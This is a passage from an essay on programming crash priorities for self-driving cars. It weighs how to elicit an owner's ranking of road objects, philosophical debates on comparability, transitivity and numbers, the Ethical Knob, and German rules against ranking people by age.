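In one scenario, several pedestrians come close to the car, and the default rulebook favours a sudden lane change to keep its distance from them. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, so the procedure moved predictability above the rules on keeping extra distance. Chang and colleagues suggest that people may have considered who caused the danger, since the pedestrians had approached the car.

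If Ana chose between whole manoeuvres, a program could apply the same procedure to her tiers, but swaps can only change their order. She might refuse a 5 per cent risk to the adult to save the dog, but accept a 0.01 per cent risk. Under strict priority, no order of the adult and the dog would match both choices.

### Ethical goal functions

A rulebook still puts some concerns strictly above others. An ethical goal function instead gives each possible outcome a value by adding up its attributes:

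value = *w*₁ × *u*₁ + *w*₂ × *u*₂ + …

Here *u* is the value of an outcome on one attribute, such as physical harm, and *w* is that attribute's weight. Road objects have no fixed rank, so the value of hitting the same adult could vary with his injuries, his responsibility for the danger, and whether the car broke the law.

In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to rate the relevance of various attributes from 1 to 5. In life-or-death scenarios, physical harm averaged 4.61, the legality of the car's action 2.42, and avoiding damage to the car 2.01. In ordinary driving, damage to the car rose to 3.80 and legality to 3.07. Prompted by participants, the researchers also added environmental harm, which includes harm to animals and property. Ana's dog, deer and parked car would all fall under that one attribute.

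Ratings of relevance don't show how people trade one attribute against another. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) describes a further experiment in which 89 people, mostly students, each made 24 choices between two actions by the car. They could also choose neither. The outcomes differed in physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, how much of their life the victim had lived, legality and environmental harm.

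The resulting function has two stages. If one option causes no injury or a minor one and the other causes a severe injury or death, the car chooses the less harmful option. If both options are in the same harm group, the car adds up the fitted weights for each and picks the option with the higher total. The first stage takes strict priority, but the main experiment didn't test it because no question compared options from different harm groups. The researchers based that stage on a pilot study in which physical harm dominated people's choices.

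The problem with choice scores also affects the second stage. In life-or-death scenarios, a severe injury has a fitted value of 0.455, a death −0.697 and a severe traffic violation by the car −1.87. An option with both a severe injury and a severe violation totals −1.415. If everything else is equal, a lawful option that kills someone scores higher, at −0.697. A car following the function would let the person die rather than break the law and injure them severely.

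That probably isn't what the participants wanted, since legality had low relevance in the earlier ratings. The fitted values describe how much each attribute affected choices in which every option involved a severe injury or a death. Some of the estimates were also strongly correlated, which makes individual values less certain. Even if the fitted values are accurate, the model gives only a 67 per cent chance that a participant would choose the lawful death over the unlawful injury, but the car would make that choice every time.

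The complete function predicted 63.8 per cent of choices on average on held-out data. Participants rarely chose neither action, so guessing at random between the two would have been right almost half the time.

The questions also described each outcome as certain. A 5 per cent risk of death isn't one of the levels of physical harm, so a designer must add a rule for probabilities before using the function to choose between Ana's dog and the adult. Multiplying the fitted values by 0.95 and 0.05 would again treat the strength of people's choices as the size of the harm.

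## Whether moral priority has the structure of a ranking

Questions about risk can measure how much worse Ana considers one loss than another, but they take for granted that the losses belong on one scale. The argument that a single ranking can guide her car has four premises:

1. Any two road objects are comparable: one matters more, or they are tied.
2. The comparisons are transitive.
3. An object's priority does not depend on the situation in which the car meets it.
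4. The priorities of single objects settle choices between groups.

If all four premises are true, one ranking is enough to decide any collision whose outcomes are certain, and a further rule is needed only when outcomes are uncertain. There are serious objections to each.

### What the numbers prove

Completeness and transitivity matter to a programmer because together they let the car store a ranking as one number per object. A theorem guarantees that numbers can represent any complete and transitive order of finitely many objects, with higher numbers for higher-ranked objects and equal numbers for tied ones.

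The proof gives a method for finding the numbers. For each object, the program counts how many objects on the list rank equal to or below it, including the object itself. In Ana's four tiers, the child gets 6, the adult 5, the parked car, the deer and the dog 4 each, and the cone 1.

Transitivity ensures that a higher-ranked object has a higher count of objects it matches or beats. The adult ranks above the deer, so he also beats everything the deer matches or beats, and his count can't be lower than the deer's. It is higher because he is in his own count but not in the deer's. Completeness ensures that every pair has an order for the counts to match.

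The theorem doesn't prove that anybody's priorities meet its two conditions. For Ana's original fifteen answers, the count gives the parked car, the deer and the dog 3 each, even though she chose between them every time. The order of any set of numbers is complete and transitive, so a program that stores one number per object imposes both conditions before she answers a question.

The numbers also don't measure how much objects matter, because the tiers could just as well have the numbers 1,000, 7, 3 and 2. The theorem covers only finite lists. The strict priority rule for risks to an adult and a dog is complete and transitive, but if both risks can take any value between 0 and 1, no way of giving each pair of risks a single number can represent the rule.

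If a car multiplies numbers by probabilities, the preferences behind those numbers must satisfy more than completeness and transitivity. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) adds independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing the same outcome into two gambles doesn't reverse a preference between them. Continuity implies that some risk of killing an adult is small enough to be better than certainly killing a dog, so an owner who would kill the dog to spare the adult even the smallest risk violates it. Gustafsson claims to have compelling arguments for the other three conditions, but not for continuity.

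### Completeness

Suppose the car must hit either a deer or a roadside sculpture, and Ana can't say which matters more. To check whether she considers them tied, the program can put a traffic cone next to the sculpture, so that the car hits either the deer or both the sculpture and the cone. The cone would break a tie, as it would between two identical parked cars. If she still can't say, she doesn't consider the deer and the sculpture tied.

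This is a version of what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls the small-improvement argument. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) illustrate it with Joseph Raz's example of choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. A slightly improved legal career doesn't seem better than the musical one either, so the original two can't have been equally good. Raz calls such options incommensurable.

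Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly worse than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small difference of a single kind can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so going back up the series, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much like the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

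Defenders of completeness have other explanations for Ana's difficulty. She may not know enough about the deer or the sculpture. Or "matters more" may be vague, like "bald". In that case one of the ordinary relations holds, but it is indeterminate which. Both explanations fit the cone test, because a cone makes too little difference to settle a comparison that is uncertain or vague. The test can therefore stop a program from recording a false tie, but it can't show whether the objects are incomparable.

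A designer might store the person's uncertainty as a range of scores, such as 3 to 7 for the deer and 4 to 6 for the sculpture, and treat overlapping ranges as undecided. If the sculpture with the cone has a range of 4.1 to 6.1, that range still overlaps with the deer's, as it should. But it also overlaps with the range for the sculpture alone, so the program treats that comparison as undecided too, even though losing the cone as well is worse. Chang argues more generally in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges can't represent parity.

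#### The reply that a car must act anyway

The car will hit one of the two objects, so its program has to select one even if this debate is unresolved. That makes the car's behaviour complete, but it doesn't show that moral priority is complete. A person may also have to pick a career, and her choice doesn't prove that the career was better.

It is harder to say what would justify the car's choice. Under optimisation, a justified choice must be at least as good as the alternative, so no choice between incomparable objects is justified. The economist Amartya Sen contrasts this with maximisation, which only requires that the choice isn't worse than the alternative, so the car may hit either object. Chang requires a positive relation between the options, but counts parity as one.

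Maximisation can lead to unnecessary losses when the car meets similar cases repeatedly. Suppose it spares a sculpture and hits a deer in one emergency. In the next, it spares a deer and hits a sculpture and the cone beside it. Maximisation permits each choice, but the car has now hit a deer, a sculpture and a cone. If it had made the opposite choice each time, it would have hit only a sculpture and a deer.

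John Broome, discussing a similar problem about careers, argues that when you choose one option over another, you also decide to choose it over anything worse than the option you rejected. If the car has spared the sculpture over the deer, it should also spare the sculpture with the cone. Chang reaches a similar result by arguing that when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so create a reason to keep choosing it. Ana could make such commitments before she drives. The program should record them as commitments, since they aren't evidence that she thinks one object matters more.

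Incomparability also complicates decisions under uncertainty. Suppose the car detects a deer on one side and a sculpture on the other but can't tell which is which, and steering left would leave slightly more room to brake. If the deer is on the left, the car can hit the deer or hit the sculpture slightly faster, and neither outcome is better. If the sculpture is on the left, the car can hit the sculpture or hit the deer slightly faster, and again neither is better. Yet steering left gives the same even chance of hitting each object, at a lower speed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Caspar Hare argues that we should take the small improvement in cases like this. On that view, the car should steer left, even though doing so isn't better in either possible arrangement.

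### Transitivity

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, she trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to trade B for A, which leaves her with A again but less money.

We can try this on Ana's cycle. Suppose the parked car, the deer and the dog are all in danger, and her car can spare only one and is set to spare the deer. She would accept switching the setting to the parked car, because she spares it over the deer. She would then accept switching it to the dog, because she spares the dog over the parked car. Finally, she would pay a little to switch it from the dog back to the deer.

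Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that critics have disputed both steps of the argument: that a person with cyclical preferences is open to exploitation, and that this makes her irrational. Nobody will sell Ana new settings in the last second before a crash, and if she foresaw the third offer, she could refuse the first. But her cycle causes a problem even if nobody exploits it, because whichever of the three objects the car spares, she would rather it had spared one of the others.

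#### Arguments against transitivity

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have proposed counterexamples to the transitivity of "better than". Carlson quotes one by Rachels in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*. It starts with one year of excruciating agony, followed by 100 years of slightly less intense pain, then 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than that. The series ends with mild pain lasting 10⁵⁰ years. Each stage seems worse than the one before, since the pain is only a little weaker but lasts a hundred times as long. If "worse than" is transitive, the mild pain at the end must be worse than the year of agony, but many people would say the agony is worse.

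In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) connects such cases with two views of value. On the internal aspects view, the value of an outcome depends only on its own features. On the essentially comparative view, as Dancy (2005) describes it in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, the factors that matter can vary with the alternatives being compared. In Rachels's series, duration might matter most when comparing neighbouring stages, and intensity when comparing the two ends.

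Handfield replies in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that the comparative view gives very limited support for intransitivity. Factors can vary between pairs without producing a cycle. For example, if Ana compared people by age but used only "human" and "alive" for every other pair, she would rank the child first, then the adult, then the two animals in a tie, then the two lifeless things in a tie.

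*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* constructs similar series that mix good and bad experiences. In these series, opponents of transitivity would have to conclude that something good is worse than something that isn't good, which the paper considers impossible. *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015) accepts that transitivity conflicts with other common beliefs about value, but finds only one of Temkin's examples, which involves infinity, particularly troubling. These replies make it reasonable to keep transitivity as a default, though doing so means giving up some judgements that many people find obvious.

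#### Whether Ana has made a mistake

Ana may have decided each pair for a different reason: the car's owner, her passengers' safety and the dog's pain. If so, she should check whether each reason also applies to the other pairs. For example, hitting a parked car is at least as dangerous to her passengers as hitting a deer. If she forgot this when she compared the car with the dog, she made an error and can correct it.

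But she could also reach the cycle by considering the same three reasons every time. Suppose she thinks that heavier objects are more dangerous to hit, that losing a dog is worse for its owner than losing a car, and that the deer would suffer most because nobody would take it to a vet.

| Reason to spare an object | Strongest for | Next | Weakest for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to her passengers | parked car | deer | dog |
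| Loss to an owner | dog | parked car | deer |
| Suffering | deer | dog | parked car |

Two of the three reasons favour the parked car over the deer, two favour the deer over the dog, and two favour the dog over the parked car. If she spares the object that more reasons favour in each pair, she produces exactly her cycle without making a mistake or changing her reasons.

This method leaves out how strong the reasons are. If Ana gave each reason a fixed weight, scored how strongly it applied to each object, and added up the weighted scores, ranking the objects by their totals couldn't produce a cycle. She could refuse to fix the weights, as an essentially comparative view allows, but she would then need to explain why, for instance, her passengers' safety counts for less when the other object is a dog.

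The program's instructions could also include the assumption that her passengers are safe, which removes the first row. The dog then comes before the parked car on both remaining reasons. The result has no cycle, but it still isn't transitive, because the dog and the car each tie with the deer but not with each other. Mongin points out that the classic money pump doesn't cover cases without a cycle, and discusses Gustafsson's 2010 attempt to extend it to them using lotteries.

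Finally, Ana may have been unable to compare the three objects and picked one each time because the program required an answer. Random picks sometimes form a cycle. In that case her preferences violate completeness, and the program should record that she couldn't compare the objects.

### The same adult in different situations

A ranking gives an adult the same place whether he is crossing on green, crossing on red or standing on the pavement. Many people would treat these cases differently. One argument is that someone who knowingly crosses on red accepts a risk and so has a weaker claim to protection. By the same reasoning, a person on the pavement may have a stronger claim than anyone in the road.

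How the car comes to hit someone may matter too. In the trolley problem, people are much more willing to divert the trolley than to push a man in front of it, although one person dies and five survive either way. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, swerving into an adult is worse than failing to steer away from him. This objection is particularly difficult for a ranking of objects, because the adult has the same place in the ranking in both cases.

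The usual reply is to write the situation into the object's description, so that "adult crossing on red" and "adult on the pavement" become separate entries. On Ana's list, the child and the adult would each need three entries (crossing on green, crossing on red and on the pavement), and the other four objects would each need two (on the road and beside it). That makes 14 entries and 91 pairs. Testing whether swerving matters would require Ana to judge each pair twice, once with each object in the car's path. At ten seconds each, the 182 questions would take about 30 minutes, compared with two and a half minutes for her original fifteen. Splitting every entry by one more yes/no fact would raise the total to 756 questions, which would take just over two hours.

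Sorting the 14 entries would take at most 41 questions, assuming that her choices are transitive and that swerving makes no difference.

The reply also has to limit descriptions to facts about an object that stay the same whatever it is compared with. Otherwise, "parked car compared with a deer" and "parked car compared with a dog" could be separate entries, and Ana's cycle would disappear from the list even though her answers hadn't changed. The list would then only repeat her answers and couldn't predict a new one.

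#### Fixed penalties and the Moral Machine

A simpler method is to set fixed penalties for crossing on red and for having to swerve, as in one of the Moral Machine models described earlier. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* compared such models using about 12.5 million choices, training them on 80 per cent of the data and testing them on the rest.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
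| Every character counts equally | 57.1% |
| One value for people, another for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate value for each of the 20 types of character | 73.2% |
| Separate values, plus penalties for illegal crossing and swerving | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The two penalties brought the simple model close to the network, but the researchers found individual dilemmas in which the simple model was badly wrong.

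| Choice | People who made it | Model with penalties | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare a pregnant woman crossing illegally over a cat crossing legally | 78% | 41% | 80% |
| Spare a boy crossing illegally over an old man crossing legally | 65% | 35% | 66% |
| Spare a boy over a man | 89% | 58% | 90% |

The car would have had to swerve to spare the pregnant woman, so the model subtracted both penalties from her value and put her below the cat. The participants gave these circumstances much less weight when the choice was between a person and an animal, or when age was the main difference. Their preference for humans over animals was weak or even reversed when all the humans were criminals.

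Adding features for the kind of choice, the remedy described earlier, raised accuracy from 76.3 to 77.1 per cent. The average gain is small, but ranking a pregnant woman below a cat would be an appalling mistake even if the case rarely came up.

These results count against fixed penalties. Separate entries could avoid the mistake about the pregnant woman, because "woman crossing on red" would have its own place above the cat. Separate entries wouldn't help if the importance of age or legality depends on the other object in the comparison, as the essentially comparative view allows. Pooled data can't show whether any one person's values change this way.

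### Five dogs or one adult

Ana's ranking puts an adult above a dog, but it doesn't cover a choice between hitting one adult and hitting five dogs. A program could compare the highest-ranked member of each group first. The adult would then come before any number of dogs, a relation that the philosopher James Griffin calls trumping. But the same rule would spare one child over two or even fifty adults.

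Adding up scores avoids that result, but then some number of dogs outweighs the adult. A designer could make each additional dog count half as much as the one before. If the first dog counts as 1, the total never reaches 2, so an adult with a score of 2 always comes first. But the tenth dog would count only 1/512 as much as the first, though its death is just as bad for it. Two people could agree on the ranking of single objects and still disagree about all of these cases, so a program needs separate judgments about groups.

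John Taurek denied in 1977 that numbers should count even among people. Pomona College's *Do Numbers Count?* (2021), a page for an ethics course, describes his example of a drug that can save either one person who needs the whole dose or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek thought you would do nothing wrong by giving it to the one. We save five valuable objects rather than one because of their total value, but he thought we shouldn't treat people this way. Each of the five would lose only one life, just as the single person would. He said he would perhaps toss a coin to show equal concern for everyone.

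Derek Parfit replied that because each person counts equally, more people count for more. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices. The cone test suggests one way this could happen. Suppose the car can spare one person or five, and a sixth person then joins the five. Taurek would be willing to toss a coin between one and five, and also between one and six. But sparing six is better for the sixth person than sparing the other five, and worse for nobody, so sparing one and sparing five can't have been tied. If they are incomparable, a series of permitted choices could end with an unnecessary death, just as the earlier series ended with the loss of a cone.

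These replies seem to give us enough reason to reject the claim that numbers never matter, but they don't show that we must always save the larger group. Lawlor argues in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that numbers can matter without requiring this.

### Lotteries between equal claims

One way to combine numbers with fairness is a weighted lottery, in which a larger group gets a larger chance. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, defends this option. If the chances are in proportion to the size of the groups, the three methods compare as follows:

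| Method | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 17% | 83% | 4.3 |

The weighted lottery gives the single person some chance of being saved, but on average it saves about 0.7 fewer lives than always saving the larger group. That seems a large loss when the groups differ this much in size.

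The case for a lottery is stronger when there is one person on each side. Suppose the car must hit one of two children, and a traffic cone stands beside one of them. If the children were tied in the ordinary sense, the cone would determine which child the car hit. Most people would find that outrageous. The children's claims remain equal despite a small addition to one side, and a ranking can't represent that kind of equality.

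*Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) describes the same conflict in healthcare and public policy, where an allocator can choose a slightly better outcome or give both parties an equal chance. Standard cost-benefit analysis gives fair chances no value of their own, so it always favours the better outcome, even if the improvement is tiny. A car could easily give equal chances by drawing a random number. A fixed rule, such as staying in lane when the claims are equal, would be more predictable for other road users and, like a random draw, wouldn't select anyone for personal characteristics.

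People may prefer equal treatment more often than forced choices suggest. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reviews experiments by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray. When participants had only two options, 96.1 per cent wanted cars to save children over elderly people. A second study also offered equal treatment, and reduced the risk that participants would take this to mean that nobody died. In that study, 38.8 per cent wanted to save the children and 61.1 per cent chose equality, but 81.6 per cent still wanted to save more lives rather than fewer.

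Awad and colleagues replied that Moral Machine visitors could correct their results with sliders and still showed strong preferences, including one for sparing young people. Paulo and colleagues suggest that visitors may have been reluctant to contradict choices they had just made. They add that "equality" could mean ignoring personal features or choosing at random, and that participants may have understood it differently. Ana might likewise spare a child rather than an adult when she has to choose, but prefer that the car ignore age, so the program should ask her directly whether age should count.

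### What a person prefers and what is right

Even if Ana's answers met all four premises, they would only describe Ana. Inferring what the car ought to do from them is the step Keeling criticised in the Osnabrück research. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) treat this inference as a form of the naturalistic fallacy, which derives what ought to be from what is.

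A designer could add the missing premise that machines ought to reflect the values people actually show. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject this premise because most people cheat a little, and some societies have practised and condoned slavery. They also give the example of a culture that values members of a minority less. A designer who filters out such preferences is applying ethical principles, and should state and justify them. The Moral Machine's creators also made an ethical choice when they left race out of their dilemmas.

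The same caution applies to scores. A score that reproduces Ana's choices is often called a utility, but utilitarians use that word for something valuable in itself, such as happiness. Ana may have spared the parked car because she feared a lawsuit or because she dislikes deer, and a score based on her choices would include those motives. LaCroix (2022) similarly argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that tests using survey answers as a proxy for moral facts measure how closely a program agrees with people. On such a test, 90 per cent accuracy means that a model predicts 90 per cent of Ana's answers, whether or not those answers are morally right.

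The philosopher John Harris goes further and calls the Moral Machine useless for ethics, comparing it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues answer that majorities can be wrong, but so can moral philosophers, and research has not found that philosophers' intuitions are more reliable than other people's. They cite David Miller's view that we should test a theory of justice partly against everyday beliefs about justice. They add that the gap between opinion and morality would be narrower if moral truth depended on a group's beliefs and practices. These are good reasons to treat Ana's answers as evidence, though they can still be mistaken.

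Ana's answers can also differ in structure from morality itself. If moral priority is transitive, at least one answer in her cycle is wrong, though logic alone can't identify which. If it isn't transitive, even someone whose answers form a perfect ranking may have made a mistake. Ana only has to report her own attitude when she says what she would prefer, but when she says what the car *should* do, she makes a judgement that could be false, and she may want to change it if somebody gives her a good reason.

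## Which parts of the ranking a person may set

Ana's ranking affects people who had no say in it, such as an adult her car hits because she ranked a child higher. Even if her answers are consistent and well considered, she may not be entitled to impose all of them on other road users.

### Autonomy and other people's risk

One argument for personal settings is that nobody else has a better claim to decide. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) cites Jason Millar, who describes technologies as moral proxies that carry out moral choices on somebody's behalf, and argues that users, rather than designers, should keep responsibility for those choices. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) adds that autonomy is especially important when a person's own life is at stake. With a personal setting, an owner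 could tell her car to sacrifice her rather than several pedestrians.

That argument works best when the risk falls on the owner. Ana's six objects are all outside her car, so her ranking only moves danger from one stranger, animal or thing to another. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* acknowledges that people may want different ethical emphases, but concludes that the weights in such a program should come from a consensus among all road users. This seems right for choices between people, but consensus matters less for dogs and traffic cones.

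### The Ethical Knob

The Ethical Knob is a proposed dial that sets how much a passenger's life counts against the lives of people outside the car. The user chooses the setting, as with the Sheffield menu of moral theories, but the dial covers only this one trade-off. In the altruistic position, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others, and in the egoistic position it always sacrifices others to save its passengers. In the impartial position, every life counts equally and the car minimises the number of deaths.

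Three dial positions are enough if the car knows who will die. For uncertain cases, Contissa and colleagues make the dial continuous. The passenger's life has a weight of *x* and another person's life has a weight of 1 − *x*. The car applies the expected-harm rule with these weights.

Suppose the passenger sets *x*, the weight on her own life, to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the pedestrian's. Swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing her, and staying on course has a 90 per cent chance of killing him. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying on course, so the car swerves. If the risk to the pedestrian were 70 per cent, the weighted risk of staying on course would fall to 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

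Small movements near the end of the dial have large effects. The passenger counts 1.5 times as much as a pedestrian at 0.6, 19 times as much at 0.95, and 99 times as much at 0.99. At 0.99, the car would take an action certain to kill a pedestrian rather than one with a 2 per cent risk of killing its passenger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should excuse this, and leave it to each legal system to limit how selfish a setting can be. They would hold the manufacturer liable as well if the dial allowed an illegal choice, and they expect selfish settings to raise insurance premiums.

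The case for the dial is partly legal. A driver who kills somebody to save her own life can often invoke a state of necessity, a defence for people facing a serious danger that they didn't cause and can't otherwise avoid. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance isn't in danger, so the defence may not apply. With the dial, the person at risk makes the choice, so she could escape punishment, though she might still have to pay compensation.

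This reasoning doesn't apply to Ana's ranking. When the passenger is safe either way, Contissa and colleagues would have the car ignore the dial and minimise deaths. Ana would be choosing between strangers while safe herself, which puts her in much the same position as the programmer.

### A dial that the car sets for itself

In a later version, the car learns how to set the knob. Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) had simulated cars learn from collisions to find a compromise between passengers' preferences and social values (*A genetic approach to the ethical knob*). Student lecture notes on the system, *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, describe a neural network in each car that uses the number of pedestrians present, how badly everyone might be hurt, and the attitude the passenger selected.

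A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, finds the numbers inside these networks:

1. The program creates a population of cars that behave randomly.
2. The cars go through collision scenarios and collect rewards and penalties.
3. The program selects the most successful networks and combines them to produce the next generation.
4. It repeats the process until the networks perform well.

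According to the notes, a car earns a reward if it swerves when the average car would go straight, because swerving reduces the expected losses. It gets a penalty if it goes straight when the average car would swerve. The standard therefore depends on how other cars behave. In a selfish population, a car can earn rewards by being slightly less selfish than the rest, even if its behaviour is unacceptable. The passenger also loses some control, because her chosen attitude is only one of several inputs.

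### The argument for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that personal settings would make everybody less safe. In their example, as Deng Pan (2022) summarises it, three people travel in two cars, two in one and one in the other, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. Suppose everyone in one of the cars must die. Under a mandatory setting that minimises deaths, only the person travelling alone dies. If each car instead protects its own occupants, and either car is equally likely to determine the outcome, an average of 1.5 people die.

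We can turn this into a game between Ana and everybody else. Suppose her setting controls whichever car she is in, and the others all use the same setting as each other. Her chance of dying in such a crash is then:

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Ana minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Ana protects herself | 1/6 | 1/2 |

For instance, if she protects herself and the others minimise deaths, she dies only when she is alone (one chance in three) and the other car decides (one chance in two).

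Whatever the others do, Ana is safer if she protects herself. Everyone has the same incentive, so they all choose the selfish setting and face a one-in-two chance of dying instead of one in three. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a mandatory setting solves it by removing the selfish option.

The mandatory setting is in everyone's interest only if people don't know which seat they will be in. Someone who always travels alone would die in every crash of this kind under that setting, but in only half of them if every car protected its occupants.

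People may also be less selfish than the game assumes. Participants in a representative German survey by Krügel were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. Governments and insurers could also make selfish settings expensive without banning them. In later slides, Contissa and colleagues describe a simulation of 1,000 cars that adjusted their dials over 1,000 rounds. The cars became altruistic when individual choices carried high costs, but quickly became egoistic when the costs, such as fines or insurance premiums, were low. These results are preliminary and depend on costs the researchers chose.

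A car has crash priorities even if it only ever brakes in its lane. It would therefore still have them without personal or mandatory ethics settings, both of which *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects.

Putting a child above an adult doesn't make Ana any safer, so the prisoner's dilemma doesn't apply to her ranking. One can still object that other people bear the risk.

### Whether people would buy the car

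A mandatory setting could lead to more deaths if it discouraged people from buying self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Takaguchi and colleagues call this the utility paradox. They surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan online, using convenience samples that may not represent either country. The three settings were to save the most people, to save the car's occupants and to save pedestrians.

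| Response | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to buy a driverless car, no setting specified | 74% | 82% |
| Likely to buy under the most popular mandatory setting | 47% (save occupants) | 60% (save pedestrians) |
| Not likely to buy under any of the three mandatory settings | 23% | 21% |
| Would choose "save the most" for their own car | 46% | 25% |
| Would choose "save the occupants" | 23% | 16% |
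| Would choose "save the pedestrians" | 23% | 57% |
| Would choose "save the occupants" if a young relative often rode in the car | 57% | 40% |

Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that a personal setting would persuade the most people to buy a self-driving car. They didn't ask directly whether people would buy a car with one, and the figures of 74 and 82 per cent come from a question asked before participants had read about the three settings. The share who were likely to buy under at least one setting may be a better estimate. It was 77 per cent in the UK and 79 per cent in Japan, well above the figures for any single mandatory setting, so the conclusion is plausible. However, each question about a mandatory setting assumed that all cars would have it, and some people might be less keen to buy if other owners could choose selfish settings.

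The researchers suggest that governments could allow personal settings at first and require cars to save the most lives once few human-driven cars remain. The survey supports letting buyers choose how the car treats its occupants, but it doesn't show that they need to rank pedestrians by age, since none of the settings did so.

A 2025 study suggests that many people might not want to rank pedestrians at all. In *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rafiee gave Australians six dilemmas with notes on the legal position. Participants could pick a fixed outcome or have the car choose at random among all the morally justifiable outcomes. Random choice was the most popular answer in five dilemmas. In the sixth, most participants preferred severely injuring a motorcyclist to letting somebody die.

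The paper gives no sample size or percentages, so we can't tell how strong these preferences were. Rafiee's proposed policy uses random choice only as a last resort, even though it was the participants' favourite option. The policy first applies rules for choosing injury over death and for directing harm towards whoever caused the danger.

### What German law allows

Rafiee left out choices based on age as discriminatory, and choices between humans and animals because the answer seemed settled. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a similar position in 2017. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property. Rule 9 forbids distinctions between possible victims based on personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental condition. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Takaguchi and colleagues also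 interpret rule 9 to mean that a car should not sacrifice pedestrians to save its occupants, which would exclude the egoistic end of the Ethical Knob.

The commission only made recommendations, but section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act is binding on cars with an autonomous driving function. It gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, its system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. *How to regulate moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars* discusses the 2021 act that introduced this section as a possible role model. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, appears to contain a similar ban.

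These rules settle nine of Ana's fifteen pairs. Eight are between a person and an animal or a thing, and the person must come first, which is also what Ana chose. The ninth is between the child and the adult. Ana's answer ranks two people by age, so the car may not use it.

The remaining six pairs are between the dog, the deer, the parked car and the cone. The German rules don't specify an order for these, so a manufacturer could let Ana decide. Her whole cycle is within these six pairs.

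### Merging tiers before training

Before training the classifier, a program can apply the German rule by moving all humans to the top tier and keeping the owner's order for everything else.

| Object | Ana's tier | Tier for training |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 1 | 1 |
| Adult pedestrian | 2 | 1 |
| Dog, deer and parked car | 3 | 2 |
| Traffic cone | 4 | 3 |

With these labels, the decision tree puts every human in tier 1 without using mass, so the scooter rider, the child and the adult all have the same priority. It still uses mass to separate the other objects.

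After merging the tiers, the program no longer trains the pairwise ranker on Ana's choice of the child over the adult. But the ranker still gives heavier objects higher scores, so it would score the adult slightly above the child. To prevent this, the program can give every human the same value for mass and any other personal feature before training.

The designer should then test the trained system with descriptions of people who differ only in age, gender, build or disability, and check that it ranks them all equally. The test should include objects that people use, such as wheelchairs. If the system ranks a person in a wheelchair differently from a person on foot, it is distinguishing by disability, even if it has no feature called "disability".

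The car still needs to recognise children, because a child may be more likely to run into the road. It can slow down earlier near a child without ranking the child above an adult. A harder case is a decision rule that considers how badly each person would be hurt. If a child would be more likely to die than an adult at the same speed, the rule might favour the child even though both are in the same tier. This would reduce the expected harm but bring age back into the decision.

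The program should keep Ana's original answers and apply these changes to a copy, since she might drive in a country with different rules. It should also notify her that it isn't using her choice between the child and the adult, or she may believe that her car will protect the child first.
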